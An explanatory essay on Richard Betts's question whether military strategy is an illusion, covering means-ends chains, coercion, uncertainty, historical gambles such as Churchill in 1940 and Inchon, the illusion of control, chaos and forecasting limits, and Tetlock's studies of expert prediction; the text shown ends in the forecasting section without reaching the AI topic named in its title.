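# Is Strategy an Illusion? Arguments over Whether Deliberate Action Can Control Outcomes, in War and in the Transition to Advanced AI

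## What does it mean to say that strategy is an illusion?

A strategy is a plan for using available means to reach a chosen end. Every strategy rests on a belief that certain actions will lead to that end, and soldiers and scholars of war have long disagreed about how often such beliefs are correct. Skeptics argue that the outcome of a war depends on so many people, accidents and reactions that no one can steer it toward a goal chosen in advance. In their view, what history books praise as good strategy is mostly luck or superior strength, seen in hindsight.

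Richard Betts (2000), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, gathered ten of the skeptics' arguments and answered each one. Betts is a political scientist, now emeritus at Columbia University, who has spent his career on war and American defense policy. He starts by separating whether strategy is necessary from whether it is possible. Almost everyone except pacifists agrees that a government that uses force needs a strategy, because without one it cannot explain how the killing will achieve anything that justifies it. But strategy could still be impossible, just as a patient can need a cure that no one has found.

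Governments justify wars by what the wars are supposed to achieve. If strategy is impossible, a government cannot connect the fighting to those goals, so it loses that justification, however good the goals are.

### What would count as real strategy

Betts defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". The idea comes from *On War* by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought in the Napoleonic Wars and left the book unfinished when he died in 1831. Clausewitz divided the conduct of war into tactics, the use of armed forces in combat, and strategy, the use of combats to achieve the war's aim.

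This definition is narrower than everyday usage. In *The Trouble with Strategy*, a later article for a military readership, Betts (2001) compared strategy to a bridge between policy and operations, and complained that officials often have the two banks but no bridge. The Pentagon's "national strategy" tends to be a statement of policy goals, and its "military strategy" a plan of operations. Both documents can exist without anyone having worked out how the operations will achieve the goals.

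According to Betts, strategy is real only if people can devise a rational plan for reaching an objective by fighting or threatening to fight, and can carry it out with actual forces. They must also be able to keep the plan working when the enemy reacts, and end up with something close to what they wanted.

People can disagree about what counts as "something close," as one of Betts's own cases shows. He rates American strategy in the 1991 Gulf War a success, provided that it is judged only from after Iraq invaded Kuwait and that its aims are taken to be expelling the Iraqi army and crippling Iraq's capacity for further aggression. Many people had also expected Saddam Hussein to fall, but he did not. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, Frank Hoffman (2020) considers the war, over the long run, a triumph without a victory. He and Betts disagree very little about what happened,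 but they judge the strategy against different aims.

The 1999 Kosovo war is even harder to judge. NATO plainly beat Serbia, but the agreement that ended the fighting left Kosovo formally under Serbian-led Yugoslavia. As Betts saw it, NATO then had to occupy the province indefinitely, break the agreement by granting independence, or hand the Albanians back to the government it had just fought to protect them from. Whether the war was a strategic success depends on what NATO was trying to do, and NATO had not been clear about that.

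### The chain from means to ends

A series of causes and effects, called the means-ends chain, connects the first shot to the political result. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, a review essay that borrows Betts's title, Karl Walling (2015) lists the chain's levels: tactics serve operations, operations serve strategy, strategy serves policy, and policy serves grand strategy and the national interest.

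Suppose a government wants its neighbor to stop sheltering raiders who cross the border. It plans to bomb three bridges and expects a chain of effects. Without the bridges, the neighbor's border garrison will run short of food and ammunition. The shortages will convince the neighbor's cabinet that the raiders do more harm than good. The cabinet will then expel the raiders, and the raids will stop.

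Now suppose the pilots hit all three bridges and the garrison does go hungry. The public across the border is furious, and the cabinet, afraid of looking weak, gives the raiders better weapons. Every military step worked, but the plan still failed because it depended on the cabinet drawing a different conclusion.

A chain like this is weaker than it looks to its planner. If a plan has four necessary links, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole plan has about a 41 percent chance of succeeding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A planner can therefore be fairly confident in every step of a plan that will probably fail, so a skeptic can doubt strategy without believing that generals are fools. The figure is only an illustration, because a good plan may have a second route around a weak link, and real links are seldom independent. A quick victory at one step, for example,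 can make the next one easier or provoke an outside power to join in.

Several writers make the same point by calling a strategy a theory. Defense Priorities, a research group that favors restraint in American foreign policy, quotes the political scientist Barry Posen, who describes grand strategy as a state's theory of how to "cause" security for itself. Hoffman calls the central idea of any strategy an untested hypothesis, and thinks American planners too often leave it unstated. Containment, the American policy toward the Soviet Union in the Cold War, had an explicit hypothesis, based on the diplomat George Kennan's judgment that the Soviet system would decay from within. In Iraq in 2003, the United States had a theory of how to defeat the Iraqi army but no comparable theory of how that defeat would produce the kind of Iraq it wanted.

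### What strategy adds to superior power

Suppose that a country with five times its enemy's soldiers and factories wins a war of attrition after several years. It won as planned, but a much worse plan might also have led to victory. Betts therefore asks what strategy contributes beyond the advantage that the winner already had. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Hoffman quotes, defines strategy by this contribution. A side has shown strategy when it does better than anyone would have predicted from the two sides' relative strength at the outset.

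This test is hard to pass, and some famous successes fail it. Betts observes that a state with power to spare can be careless and still achieve its goals. He also doubts that better decision procedures explain why the first President Bush did well in the Gulf when Lyndon Johnson had done badly in Vietnam. He thinks most of the difference was luck, because Bush faced an enemy that was highly vulnerable to modern conventional weapons.

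Wearing the enemy down can itself be a strategy, though, if a leader chooses it because he has correctly judged which side will be exhausted first, so not every war of attrition supports the skeptic. According to Hoffman, Abraham Lincoln had a theory of how to win the American Civil War and spent much of the war looking for a general who would accept and apply it. The North was stronger throughout, but someone still had to turn that strength into victory.

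Attrition also leaves open whether winning is worth the sacrifice. Betts writes that the United States could in theory have won in Vietnam by sending a million troops, occupying the North, and killing or imprisoning the communists and everyone who sympathized with them. Only a few fanatics considered this, and the sacrifice would have been far out of proportion to anything the United States stood to gain. Clausewitz held that the value of the political object must determine the size and length of the sacrifice, so a plan that demands more than the object is worth fails as strategy even if it wins the war.

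### Coercion and control

A stronger army can destroy a weaker one and still not get what its government wants, because much of what governments want from an enemy is something only the enemy can do. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you," which he called brute force and coercion. Later sections use "control" to mean brute force, which removes an opponent's ability to resist, while coercion tries to change the opponent's decision.

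Control works on things that have no will at all, such as Schelling's examples of weeds and floods. Its success depends only on having enough strength relative to the other side. But Schelling writes that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." An army can seize a hill or disarm a regiment by force alone, but it cannot make a government sign a treaty, keep to it, or hand over a fugitive that way. Schelling compares the problem to taking a man to jail. A policeman can knock him out and carry him, or can twist his arm so that walking hurts less than refusing, and the man then walks there himself.

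A person who tries coercion has to know what the opponent values and fears. The opponent has to understand which behavior will bring the pain and which will stop it, and has to believe that giving in will stop it. The two sides must also share some interest, if only in avoiding damage; if one side's whole purpose is to make the other suffer, they have nothing to bargain over. Each requirement adds a link to the means-ends chain that depends on what someone else thinks. In the example of the bridges, the pilots exercised control over the crossings, and the plan then relied on coercion for the remaining steps.

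The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling notes that the German offensive at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if it was meant to use up French infantry, and coercion if it was meant to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable to France. The distinction also depends on whose decision is at stake. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 might have frightened individual Londoners into leaving, but to Churchill's government they were a drain on efficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change its policy.

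A strategist who distrusts coercion can try to rely on control instead, but Betts points out that only a state that conquers the enemy's whole territory, abolishes its government and rules in its place can avoid the problem of turning military success into the enemy behavior it wants. Few political aims justify going that far. Most wars therefore depend at some point on a choice the enemy makes, and skeptics argue at length that governments read each other badly.

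### Three claims under one name

People who call strategy an illusion may mean quite different things:

- No one can affect events.
- People affect events, but the effects are not the ones they intended.
- People sometimes get what they intend, but they cannot do so reliably.

Hardly anyone who studies war defends the claim that leaders are powerless, since the armies they command take cities and topple governments. Betts's skeptic holds the view in the middle of the list, that force has large effects but they do not follow the plan. Refuting this view would require showing that plans succeed more often than luck and superior strength can explain. One successful war is not enough, because plans unrelated to their results would still sometimes match them by chance.

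Calling strategy unreliable accepts that strategists have some control. The question is then how much they have, how often strategies succeed, and which kinds of plan do better. If effects never follow intentions, no aim can justify a war as a means to it, but if they sometimes do, a desperate country may reasonably accept poor odds that a comfortable one should refuse. Betts ends near this position. He rates the prospects of any particular strategy as weak at best but allows that strategy can work.

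Unreliability is worse when no one can estimate the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where the odds can be estimated and "uncertainty" for those where they can't, and these are now the standard terms. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. An insurer cannot say which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. Under uncertainty, no one can assemble such a group because the situation is nearly unique.

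A cabinet deciding on war mostly faces uncertainty rather than risk. Its members may speak of a 70 percent chance, but the figure reflects how confident they are and isn't based on a set of past trials. Knight noticed that people express opinions this way, as so many successes in so many trials, and then feel toward them as they would toward any other probability. Under risk, a strategist can decide that a plan with a 30 percent chance is worth trying because the stakes are high, but under uncertainty he doesn't know whether the chance is 30 percent or 3.

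Knight did not think the line was absolute. Even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature, and the quality of a person's judgment is fairly stable from one decision to the next. That gives some hope to researchers who look for statistical patterns in past wars, but it helps a government less. An insurer can cover the loss of one house with premiums from the others, but a state that stakes its survival on one war cannot make up for losing it.

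### The ten critiques

The arguments that Betts collected fall into four groups, according to where in the making and use of a strategy the trouble arises.

| Where the trouble arises | Critique | What the skeptic argues |
|---|---|---|
| Judging and predicting | 1. Luck | No one can tell a reasonable gamble from a foolish one until the result is in. |
| | 2. Unpredictability | War is too complex and too open to accident for results to follow plans. |
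| Choosing | 3. Hidden motives | Leaders fight for personal reasons that they do not recognize, so the stated aim does not drive the choice. |
| | 4. Limits of thought | No one can keep enough factors in view to work out how the means will lead to the end. |
| | 5. Culture | Enemies from another culture misread the threats on which coercion depends. |
| Implementing | 6. Friction | Delays, accidents and errors separate the plan from its execution. |
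| | 7. Goal displacement | Military organizations come to treat their usual methods as ends in themselves. |
| | 8. The momentum of war | Enemy reactions and the demands of the fighting reshape the aims that the war was supposed to serve. |
| Political competition | 9. Democracy | Rival parties and institutions keep a government from holding to one course. |
| | 10. Compromise | Leaders split the difference between fighting hard and staying out, and the half-measure achieves nothing. |

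One of these critiques can fail without the others failing. The critique about culture applies far more to coercion than to control, because an army that occupies a province does not need its enemy to interpret a signal correctly. The critique about friction allows that the plan may have been excellent. The one about hidden motives would hold even in a perfectly predictable world, because a leader who misunderstands his own purpose can carry out every step and still serve a different aim from the one he announced. The last two critiques apply especially to the United States, as Walling notes, though they might also apply to a dictator with a divided court.

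## Can anyone tell a good strategy from a bad one before it is tried?

A government has to choose its strategy before anyone knows how the war will turn out, but historians judge that choice after they know the result. In Betts's first critique, the skeptic argues that advisers can make a respectable case for almost any plan at the moment of decision, and nobody can prove them wrong. Afterward, people mistake good luck for genius and bad luck for foolishness. If the skeptic is right, people who praise a strategy are only recognizing that its side won.

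To test the charge, one has to go back to what leaders knew when they chose.

### Churchill in 1940, Hitler in 1941

In late May 1940 the German army had trapped British and French forces around Dunkirk, and France was close to defeat. Winston Churchill, prime minister for barely two weeks, wanted to fight on, while his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore a negotiated peace through Mussolini. Churchill later wrote that the War Cabinet never had fighting on alone on its agenda, but ministers debated for three days whether to end the war, according to the Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940*.

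Churchill had asked his military chiefs about Britain's prospects. In *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality* (1940), the Chiefs of Staff Committee did not promise that the country could hold out, and gave it no chance without full American economic and financial support. They proposed to defeat Germany by blockade, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries. In a second paper, quoted in the National Archives' *Vital words of hope, 26 May 1940*, they conceded that on the face of it Germany had "most of the cards", but believed that British morale would make up for this.

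Much of this was wrong. In his introduction to a reprint of the Chiefs of Staff Committee's first paper, Sebastian Cox notes that the chiefs put the German air force at 5,500 front-line aircraft, when Germany deployed about 2,800 in the Battle of Britain. The chiefs expected oil shortages to weaken Germany's hold on Europe by the winter of 1940–41, but German oil production rose every year until 1944. The revolts came to little in the early years. The chiefs did not foresee a German attack on the Soviet Union, and their plan gave Allied armies no part in the final victory.

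Some of these errors made Britain's position look worse than it was, and others made it look better. *To continue alone*, a scholarly account of the decision, describes ministers hoping first for endless American supplies and then for American entry into the war, neither of which they could control. The historian David Reynolds called the decision the right policy for the wrong reasons. A skeptic can add that Britain was on the winning side largely because Hitler attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States.

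Those decisions now look like folly, but in 1941 well-informed people expected the attack on the Soviet Union to work. *Conference on 21 July 1940* records Hitler's suggestion that Britain might be holding out in the hope that American policy would change or that Russia would enter the war. Defeating the Soviet Union would remove the second hope. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the US Army initially estimated that the Soviet army would probably collapse within one to three months. *From Nonbelligerency to War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that the British and the Germans thought the same. In *Strategic Estimate of the Situation* (1941), written three weeks into the campaign, the acting head of US Army intelligence, Sherman Miles, thought the most one could expect was that the Soviet Union would survive "in her distant fastnesses". Had it collapsed that autumn,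 many historians would now describe the invasion as brilliant strategy.

Hitler's declaration of war on the United States, on December 11, 1941, is harder to defend. The Hudson Institute's *'Hitler's American Gamble' Review* ranks it as his worst strategic blunder, and Schmider, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, quotes historians who gave up looking for a rational explanation. But there was a case for it, and Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman, in the book the Hudson Institute reviewed, call it "a deliberate gamble". American and German vessels had been fighting in the Atlantic since September, and in November Congress had voted to let armed American merchant ships enter combat zones. Miles had predicted in July that full American entry would not affect Germany's position for the present.

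By December, though, Hitler knew more than he had in June. *From Nonbelligerency to War* describes the German army realizing by mid-August that it faced a long and exhausting struggle. In September Hitler approved an estimate that the army could not regroup for a major offensive elsewhere until well into 1942. He declared war on the United States, the world's largest industrial power, knowing he had not yet defeated the Soviet Union.

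### Inchon and the Yalu

Douglas MacArthur, the American general who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War, had a triumph and a disaster within about ten weeks. By August 1950 the North Koreans had pushed his troops into a pocket around the port of Pusan, in the southeast. He proposed to land far behind them at Inchon, near Seoul, and cut their supply lines. The tides at Inchon rise and fall by about thirty feet, so landing craft would have only a few hours before the mudflats stranded them. Senior officers in Washington had doubts, and MacArthur reportedly called the landing a 5,000-to-1 gamble. But he knew most of the North Korean army was at Pusan, and he expected such a bad harbor to be lightly defended. His troops landed on September 15 and retook Seoul by the end of the month, and the North Korean army collapsed.

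MacArthur then advanced toward the Yalu, the river that separates North Korea from China. In early October China had warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. MacArthur told President Truman there was very little chance of this. Chinese troops attacked his forces a few weeks later and withdrew into the mountains. His intelligence staff thought fewer than 100,000 of them were in Korea, and on November 24 he launched what he expected to be the final offensive. There were actually around 300,000 Chinese troops in Korea, and they drove his army back south of Seoul.

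MacArthur was as confident about advancing to the Yalu as he had been about landing at Inchon, where he had overruled doubters and been right. Still, someone could to some extent have told the two gambles apart in advance. The main hazard at Inchon was the tides, which planners could predict from tables and time the landing around. The advance to the Yalu depended mainly on whether China decided to intervene. MacArthur's troops had already taken Chinese prisoners, but he went on planning as though China had made only a token gesture.

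### How little one result shows

A victory is only weak evidence of a strategist's skill. Suppose that a sound strategist wins 40 percent of the time and a rash one 30 percent, and that an observer initially thinks a particular leader is equally likely to be either. After one victory, the observer should put the probability that the leader is sound at about 57 percent.

If 100 sound strategists and 100 rash ones each fight one war, and 40 of the sound ones and 30 of the rash ones win, then 40 of the 70 winners, or 57 percent, are sound. Of the 130 losers, 60 are sound, or 46 percent. One victory therefore raises an observer's estimate that a strategist is sound from 50 percent to 57, while one defeat lowers it to 46.

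Even a record of ten wars provides little evidence of whether a strategist is sound. If a sound strategist wins four of the ten, as expected, an observer's confidence that he is sound rises only to 56 percent. Confidence would reach about 91 percent after 40 wins in 100 wars, but no strategist fights that many.

The same arithmetic can mislead badly. An observer who counted MacArthur's victory at Inchon and his defeat near the Yalu would be about 53 percent sure that he was the sound strategist. Someone in the summer of 1940 who counted Hitler's gambles over the Rhineland, Austria, the Sudetenland, Prague and France as five straight wins would have been 81 percent sure of the same thing about Hitler.

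These figures are based on win rates that differ by only ten percentage points between the two kinds of strategist. If a sound strategist won 80 percent of the time and a rash one 20 percent, a single victory would raise the observer's confidence that the strategist was sound to 80 percent. The size of the real difference depends partly on how often strategies succeed at all, which has to be estimated from statistics on many wars.

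### Judging the bet

Betts replies that a strategy is a gamble, and that people can judge a gamble before they know the result by looking at the stakes, the odds, the consequences of failure and the alternatives. An operation that kills half the people who undergo it can be a sensible choice for a patient with a fatal illness and a bad one for a patient with a sore knee, whether or not the patient survives.

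A rough calculation combines these considerations by scoring victory at 100, defeat at 0, and the best alternative to fighting somewhere in between. Fighting is the better bet if the percentage chance of victory is higher than the alternative's score.

Suppose Churchill scored a settlement with Hitler at 10 because he thought it would reduce Britain to a vassal. He should then fight if the chance of winning is above 10 percent. If Halifax scored a settlement at 50 because he hoped for terms that left the country independent, he should fight only if that chance is above 50 percent. The two men could have agreed on every military estimate and still disagreed about whether to fight.

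Hitler's alternative in June 1941 was much better than Churchill's had been, because he controlled most of the Continent and was importing Soviet raw materials. Rossi (1949), in *The Russo-German Alliance*, points out how badly Germany needed Soviet resources, and asks why it did not try for a political compromise when Moscow sent proposals in November 1940. If Hitler's position was worth 70, he needed a 70 percent chance of victory to risk it. Intelligence estimates at the time may have put his chances that high, but a bet that makes sense only when victory is likely depends on those estimates being right. Churchill needed only to believe that his chances were not negligible, which he could do without knowing what they were. So Knight's problem of unmeasurable odds matters more for some decisions than for others.

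Leaders can rationalize the scores as easily as the odds. Hitler could have said that his position was weakening while his future enemies armed, and scored it 40 instead of 70. This objection has no complete answer, but a leader who does the calculation has to state what he stands to lose, and other people can check some of that. The calculation also measures only prudence, so a favorable result would not excuse an invasion whose aims included enslavement and mass murder.

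Betts's standard leads to some awkward verdicts. It excuses some failures, and it can also condemn a success. If the odds against the landing at Inchon really were 5,000 to 1, MacArthur deserves blame for a brilliant success, because he could have landed elsewhere at less risk. The figure was probably exaggerated for effect, though.

The first part of the Gallipoli campaign may be one of them. In 1915 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, pressed for an attack through the Dardanelles, the strait that leads toward Constantinople. Success might have knocked the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War and opened a sea route to Russia. The plan relied mostly on old battleships that the navy could spare, and the navy could call off the attack if it went badly. On March 18 mines sank three battleships, and the admiral on the spot called it off. Up to that point the possible gain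 was large and the possible loss limited. In April, however, the Allies landed an army on the Gallipoli peninsula. This was a much worse bet, because they had lost surprise and troops ashore were much harder to withdraw than ships. The campaign killed tens of thousands of men on each side before the Allies left, and most people remember the two attacks as one great blunder.

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato offer a different test in *How States Think*. According to a review in Lawfare, they call a state's decision rational if policymakers relied on credible theories and reached it through a deliberative process. An observer can apply this test before the outcome is known, without estimating the odds of success. But policymakers can deliberate well and still choose a terrible strategy. Geoffrey Roberts also points out, in his 2024 review of the book, that Stalin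 did most of his deliberating in his own head, and he doubts that this made Stalin's foreign policy less rational than Brezhnev's.

### Motives that leaders do not recognize

All of these tests assume that the leader is pursuing the aim he states. Betts's third critique, which draws on psychoanalysis, is that this assumption can be false. Leaders may go to war to prove their courage or escape humiliation while sincerely believing that they are serving the national interest.

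Lyndon Johnson was unusually open about his personal motives. He told his biographer Doris Kearns that if he let South Vietnam fall, people would see him as a coward and the United States as an appeaser. His fear for himself and his fear for the country were both reasons for the same policy, and probably not even Johnson could have said which mattered more. Hitler's strategic and ideological motives are also hard to separate. Mearsheimer and Rosato hold that he invaded the Soviet Union for strategic rather than ideological reasons. Roberts grants that there was a strategic threat to remove, but replies that Hitler's worldview led him to see war as the way to remove it.

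Claims about unconscious motives are hard to disprove. If a president attacks, a critic can say he was proving his manhood, and if he holds back, the critic can say he was overcompensating for the wish to prove it. A bad motive also doesn't make a plan bad, since a president who sends troops because he is afraid of looking weak may still send enough of them to the right place.

Where hidden motives do the most damage, I'd expect, is in deciding when to stop.

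A leader who is really fighting to avoid humiliation has no reason to quit when the war's losses outweigh the value of its official goal, because quitting would humiliate him.

### The illusion of control

The fourth critique is about the limits of thought. Even without hidden motives, people simplify hard choices by ignoring trade-offs and misjudging odds. Some of the best-known evidence comes from lotteries.

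Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion of control as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her most famous experiment. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven chose their ticket and 26 took the one they were given. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96. In another of her experiments, some people learned their lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. When Langer let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds, 64 percent of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept the worse ticket, compared with 32 percent of the rest.

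These results have not held up well as evidence that choosing makes people feel luckier. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that Langer's choosers may simply have liked the player on their ticket, or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, 399 people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. People bet 21 cents on average whether they picked their own number or received a random one. The measure could detect a difference, since choosers in a later experiment bet more (25 cents against 20) when some numbers really had better odds.

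When a prize was hidden in one of three identical boxes, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6 percent chance of holding the prize, while people who were assigned one gave theirs 32.1 percent. Klusowski and colleagues traced this small difference to a minority who already believed that one box was luckier and picked it when they could. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little. They add that real lottery players also start from beliefs, such as faith in a family birthday, so something like Langer's illusion remains.

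The later finding may be more worrying for strategy. Even if choosing an option does not make people overconfident, overconfident people still choose the options they overrate. The general who proposes an attack is likely to be the one who rates its chances highest, and a cabinet that picks the plan that looks most promising will tend to pick one that somebody has overestimated.

In another early experiment, Langer and a colleague, Jane Roth, found that people who won early in a game of pure chance came to think they were good at it. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication of their paper, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, with a smaller effect than expected, and one with mixed results. The comparison with victorious leaders, such as Hitler after France or MacArthur after Inchon, is imperfect, because war is not pure chance and a winning general has some reason to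 think better of himself. Poker is closer to war than a lottery is, and Clark and Wohl note that skill matters in poker but players still overrate theirs.

Telling people the odds of a lottery seems to reduce their illusion that they can control the result, without eliminating it (Chodzyńska and Polak, 2020, *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*). But a cabinet deciding on war rarely has anyone who can tell it the odds.

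### Irrationality or disagreement

The political scientist John Steinbruner applied the cognitive critique to government in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974). A rational official with two conflicting goals would work out how much of one to give up for more of the other. Steinbruner argued that officials facing hard problems often avoid this trade-off by considering each goal separately or persuading themselves that one policy serves both, and that they treat uncertain outcomes as settled.

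Steinbruner's main case was nuclear sharing in NATO. In the early 1960s the United States wanted to keep control of the alliance's nuclear weapons while giving its allies, above all West Germany, a share in them. Some American officials promoted a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several countries, which could fire only with American consent. The two goals conflicted, because giving the allies more say over firing would reduce American control. Steinbruner took the promoters' confidence that the fleet would satisfy everyone as a sign that their minds were screening out this trade-off. President Johnson let the plan lapse after 1964.

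Betts uses the same case to argue that observers often mistake political disagreement for irrationality. An analyst who cares mainly about military efficiency will see little sense in a fleet that adds almost nothing to NATO's firepower, but an official who cares most about binding West Germany to the West may think the fleet well worth having. The official may see the same trade-off as the analyst and weigh it differently.

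This defense works only for officials who admit that their plan gives something up. Asking a plan's advocates what it gives up is one way to check this before any results are in. Churchill could have answered that fighting on risked invasion and ruin, and Halifax that a settlement would leave Hitler master of Europe. An official who insisted that the fleet would give the Germans a real share of control without reducing Washington's had no such answer, and Steinbruner's diagnosis fits him better than Betts's.

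## Are the results of action predictable enough to plan for?

A leader can know his own motives and face every trade-off and still have no idea what his plan will do. In Betts's second critique, the skeptic argues that strategists are normally in this position. They face what Knight called uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they can't estimate the odds, so the skeptic concludes that they send people to be killed on the basis of a guess.

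Modern skeptics of strategy argue from mathematics that in some systems, a person who knows every rule and has measured the starting position very accurately can still get the outcome completely wrong. This is more worrying than soldiers' old complaint that war is complicated, because people can sometimes master a complicated subject with enough study.

### Small causes and large effects

Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, brought this argument into the study of war. He begins by defining a linear system as one whose output changes in proportion to its input, and in which the effect of two inputs together equals the sum of their separate effects. Squaring a number meets neither condition. The squares of 3 and 4 add up to 25, but the square of 3 + 4 is 49. The extra 24 comes from the interaction between the two numbers, so squaring each one separately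 leaves it out.

Engineers like linear systems because they can cut a problem into pieces, solve each piece and add up the answers. A staff officer does much the same when he estimates separately what the bombing, the blockade and the ground attack will achieve, then adds the estimates together. His total is wrong if the bombing makes the blockade more effective, or makes the population more willing to endure it.

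Some nonlinear systems are also chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can grow until they change the whole outcome. *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner's book on political prediction, describes how the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this by accident. Entering 0.506 instead of 0.506127 in a computer simulation of the weather, a difference of about one part in 4,000, could produce a very different long-term forecast, even though the equations were the same.

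Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for the passions of the people, the chance that a commander and his army face, and the policy of the government. Beyerchen takes the image literally. A pendulum hanging over one magnet soon comes to rest, but over three equally strong magnets it darts from one to another in a long, complicated path. Although the pendulum obeys Newton's laws throughout, it will almost certainly take a different path if it is released again from the same spot, as nearly as a hand can manage.

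Beyerchen also borrows from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who used "chance" for three different things:

- A great many small causes add up, as when trucks break down. Nobody knows which trucks will fail this week, but an officer with a thousand of them can estimate how many.
- A cause too small to notice grows into a large effect.
- Two chains of events that people had studied separately run into each other, as when an army plans a river crossing and an engineer upstream decides to open a dam that morning.

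Tetlock and Gardner use the Arab Spring to show how a small event can have large consequences. In December 2010, Tunisian police harassed a fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, who then set himself on fire. Four weeks later the country's president fled, and protests spread across the Arab world. A well-informed observer could have said on the morning of the incident that Tunisia was ripe for revolt, but the same was true at any time in the previous twenty years, so this would not have helped predict when a revolt would start.

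Beyerchen uses Clausewitz's text to show that Clausewitz thought of war as nonlinear, and says he is not suggesting that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. The text can't show whether actual wars are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and the modeler Joshua Epstein, whom Beyerchen quotes, raised that only as a possibility. But Clausewitz thought that some wars were close to linear. When the stakes are small and the two populations care little, a modest demand meets modest resistance, and a government can roughly match its effort to its aim.

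### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose a forecast starts with a small error that doubles every two days, and a plan based on it works until the error is a hundred times its original size. The error grows 64-fold in 12 days and 128-fold in 14, so it passes the hundredfold limit in between. In general, a forecast stays usable for *d* × log₂(*M*), where *d* is the doubling time and *M* is how many times larger the error can become before the plan fails. Here that is 2 × log₂(100), or about 13.3 days.

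If the forecaster measures the starting position ten times more accurately, the error can grow a thousandfold before it does any harm, and the forecast lasts 19.9 days, which is 6.6 days longer than before. Another tenfold improvement would add only 6.6 more days. A 100-day forecast would need measurements about eleven trillion times more accurate than the original ones. By contrast, an ordinary clock that loses a tenth as much time each day stays acceptably accurate for ten times as long.

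The two days and the hundredfold limit are illustrative figures, so they don't establish how far ahead anyone can predict a war. Errors in a military campaign have no established doubling time, and they may not double at a steady rate. In some respects war is harder to predict than weather. Meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere, but nobody has equations for how a cabinet or a frightened battalion will behave, and enemies, unlike the weather, react to plans.

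In other respects war is easier. Commanders can correct their course. With the same two-day doubling, an officer who gets accurate new reports every four days only has to cope with a fourfold growth in errors, however long the campaign lasts. An army with a large advantage can absorb mistakes that would ruin a weaker one. And the answers to some questions hardly depend on the details. In January, a forecaster in London can safely say that July will be warmer, even though she can't say whether it will rain on July 10. Beyerchen similarly allows that an observer can anticipate the general kind of pattern the pendulum will trace without being able to predict its path.

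The calculation implies that in any part of a war where errors compound, better intelligence lets a government forecast only slightly further ahead. A plan that needs a long forecast will therefore fail, however much the government spends on spies and satellites.

### Lucky streaks

If results don't follow plans, the skeptic has to explain why some commanders keep winning. One possible explanation, borrowed from finance, is luck. Many economists think share prices move roughly in a random walk, in which each step is independent of the ones before it, like successive coin tosses. If so, a fund manager who has beaten the market for years may only have been lucky, and investors can't use his record to predict how he will do next year.

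If 4,096 people each toss a fair coin twelve times and count heads as a win, about 2,048 will win the first toss, 1,024 will win the first two, and on average one will win all twelve. The chance that at least one person wins all twelve is about 63 percent. That person will look like a genius, even though the wins were luck. About one person in 32 will win the first five tosses, a run as long as Hitler's five straight successes up to the fall of France.

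A long streak is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we also know how many people were playing. If the 4,096 players had enough skill to win 60 percent of the time, about nine of them would win twelve in a row, compared with the one expected by chance, so a researcher could detect skill by counting the streaks. Military history has few such streaks to count, and leaders who won several wars often had the larger army, which improved their odds regardless of skill.

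Betts replies that war has no equivalent of an index fund. An investor who doubts that anyone can pick winning shares can buy a small piece of every company and collect the average return, but a government has to choose one strategy. If it decides to do nothing, it is betting that doing nothing will turn out better than acting.

In Betts's comparison, attrition is the closest military equivalent to index investing. A general who wears the enemy down relies on his side's men and factories instead of clever maneuvers that may fail. The comparison is limited because attrition favors the side with more men and equipment, whereas anyone can buy an index fund. Attrition also has no equivalent of indexing's very low cost. It is among the bloodiest ways to fight, and a government that chose it because it doubted its own foresight would lose many soldiers as a result.

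### The record of political experts

People can test how well they predict events by writing forecasts down and checking them against what happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did this from 1984 to 2004. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions.

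Most questions had three possible answers. An expert might have to say how likely a government was to lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated expert who gives many events a 10 percent chance will see about a tenth of them happen. An expert who discriminates well gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

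In Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, the average expert barely did better than someone who gave every possible answer an equal chance. The experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple rule that the recent past would continue. Knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90 percent confident that something would happen, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

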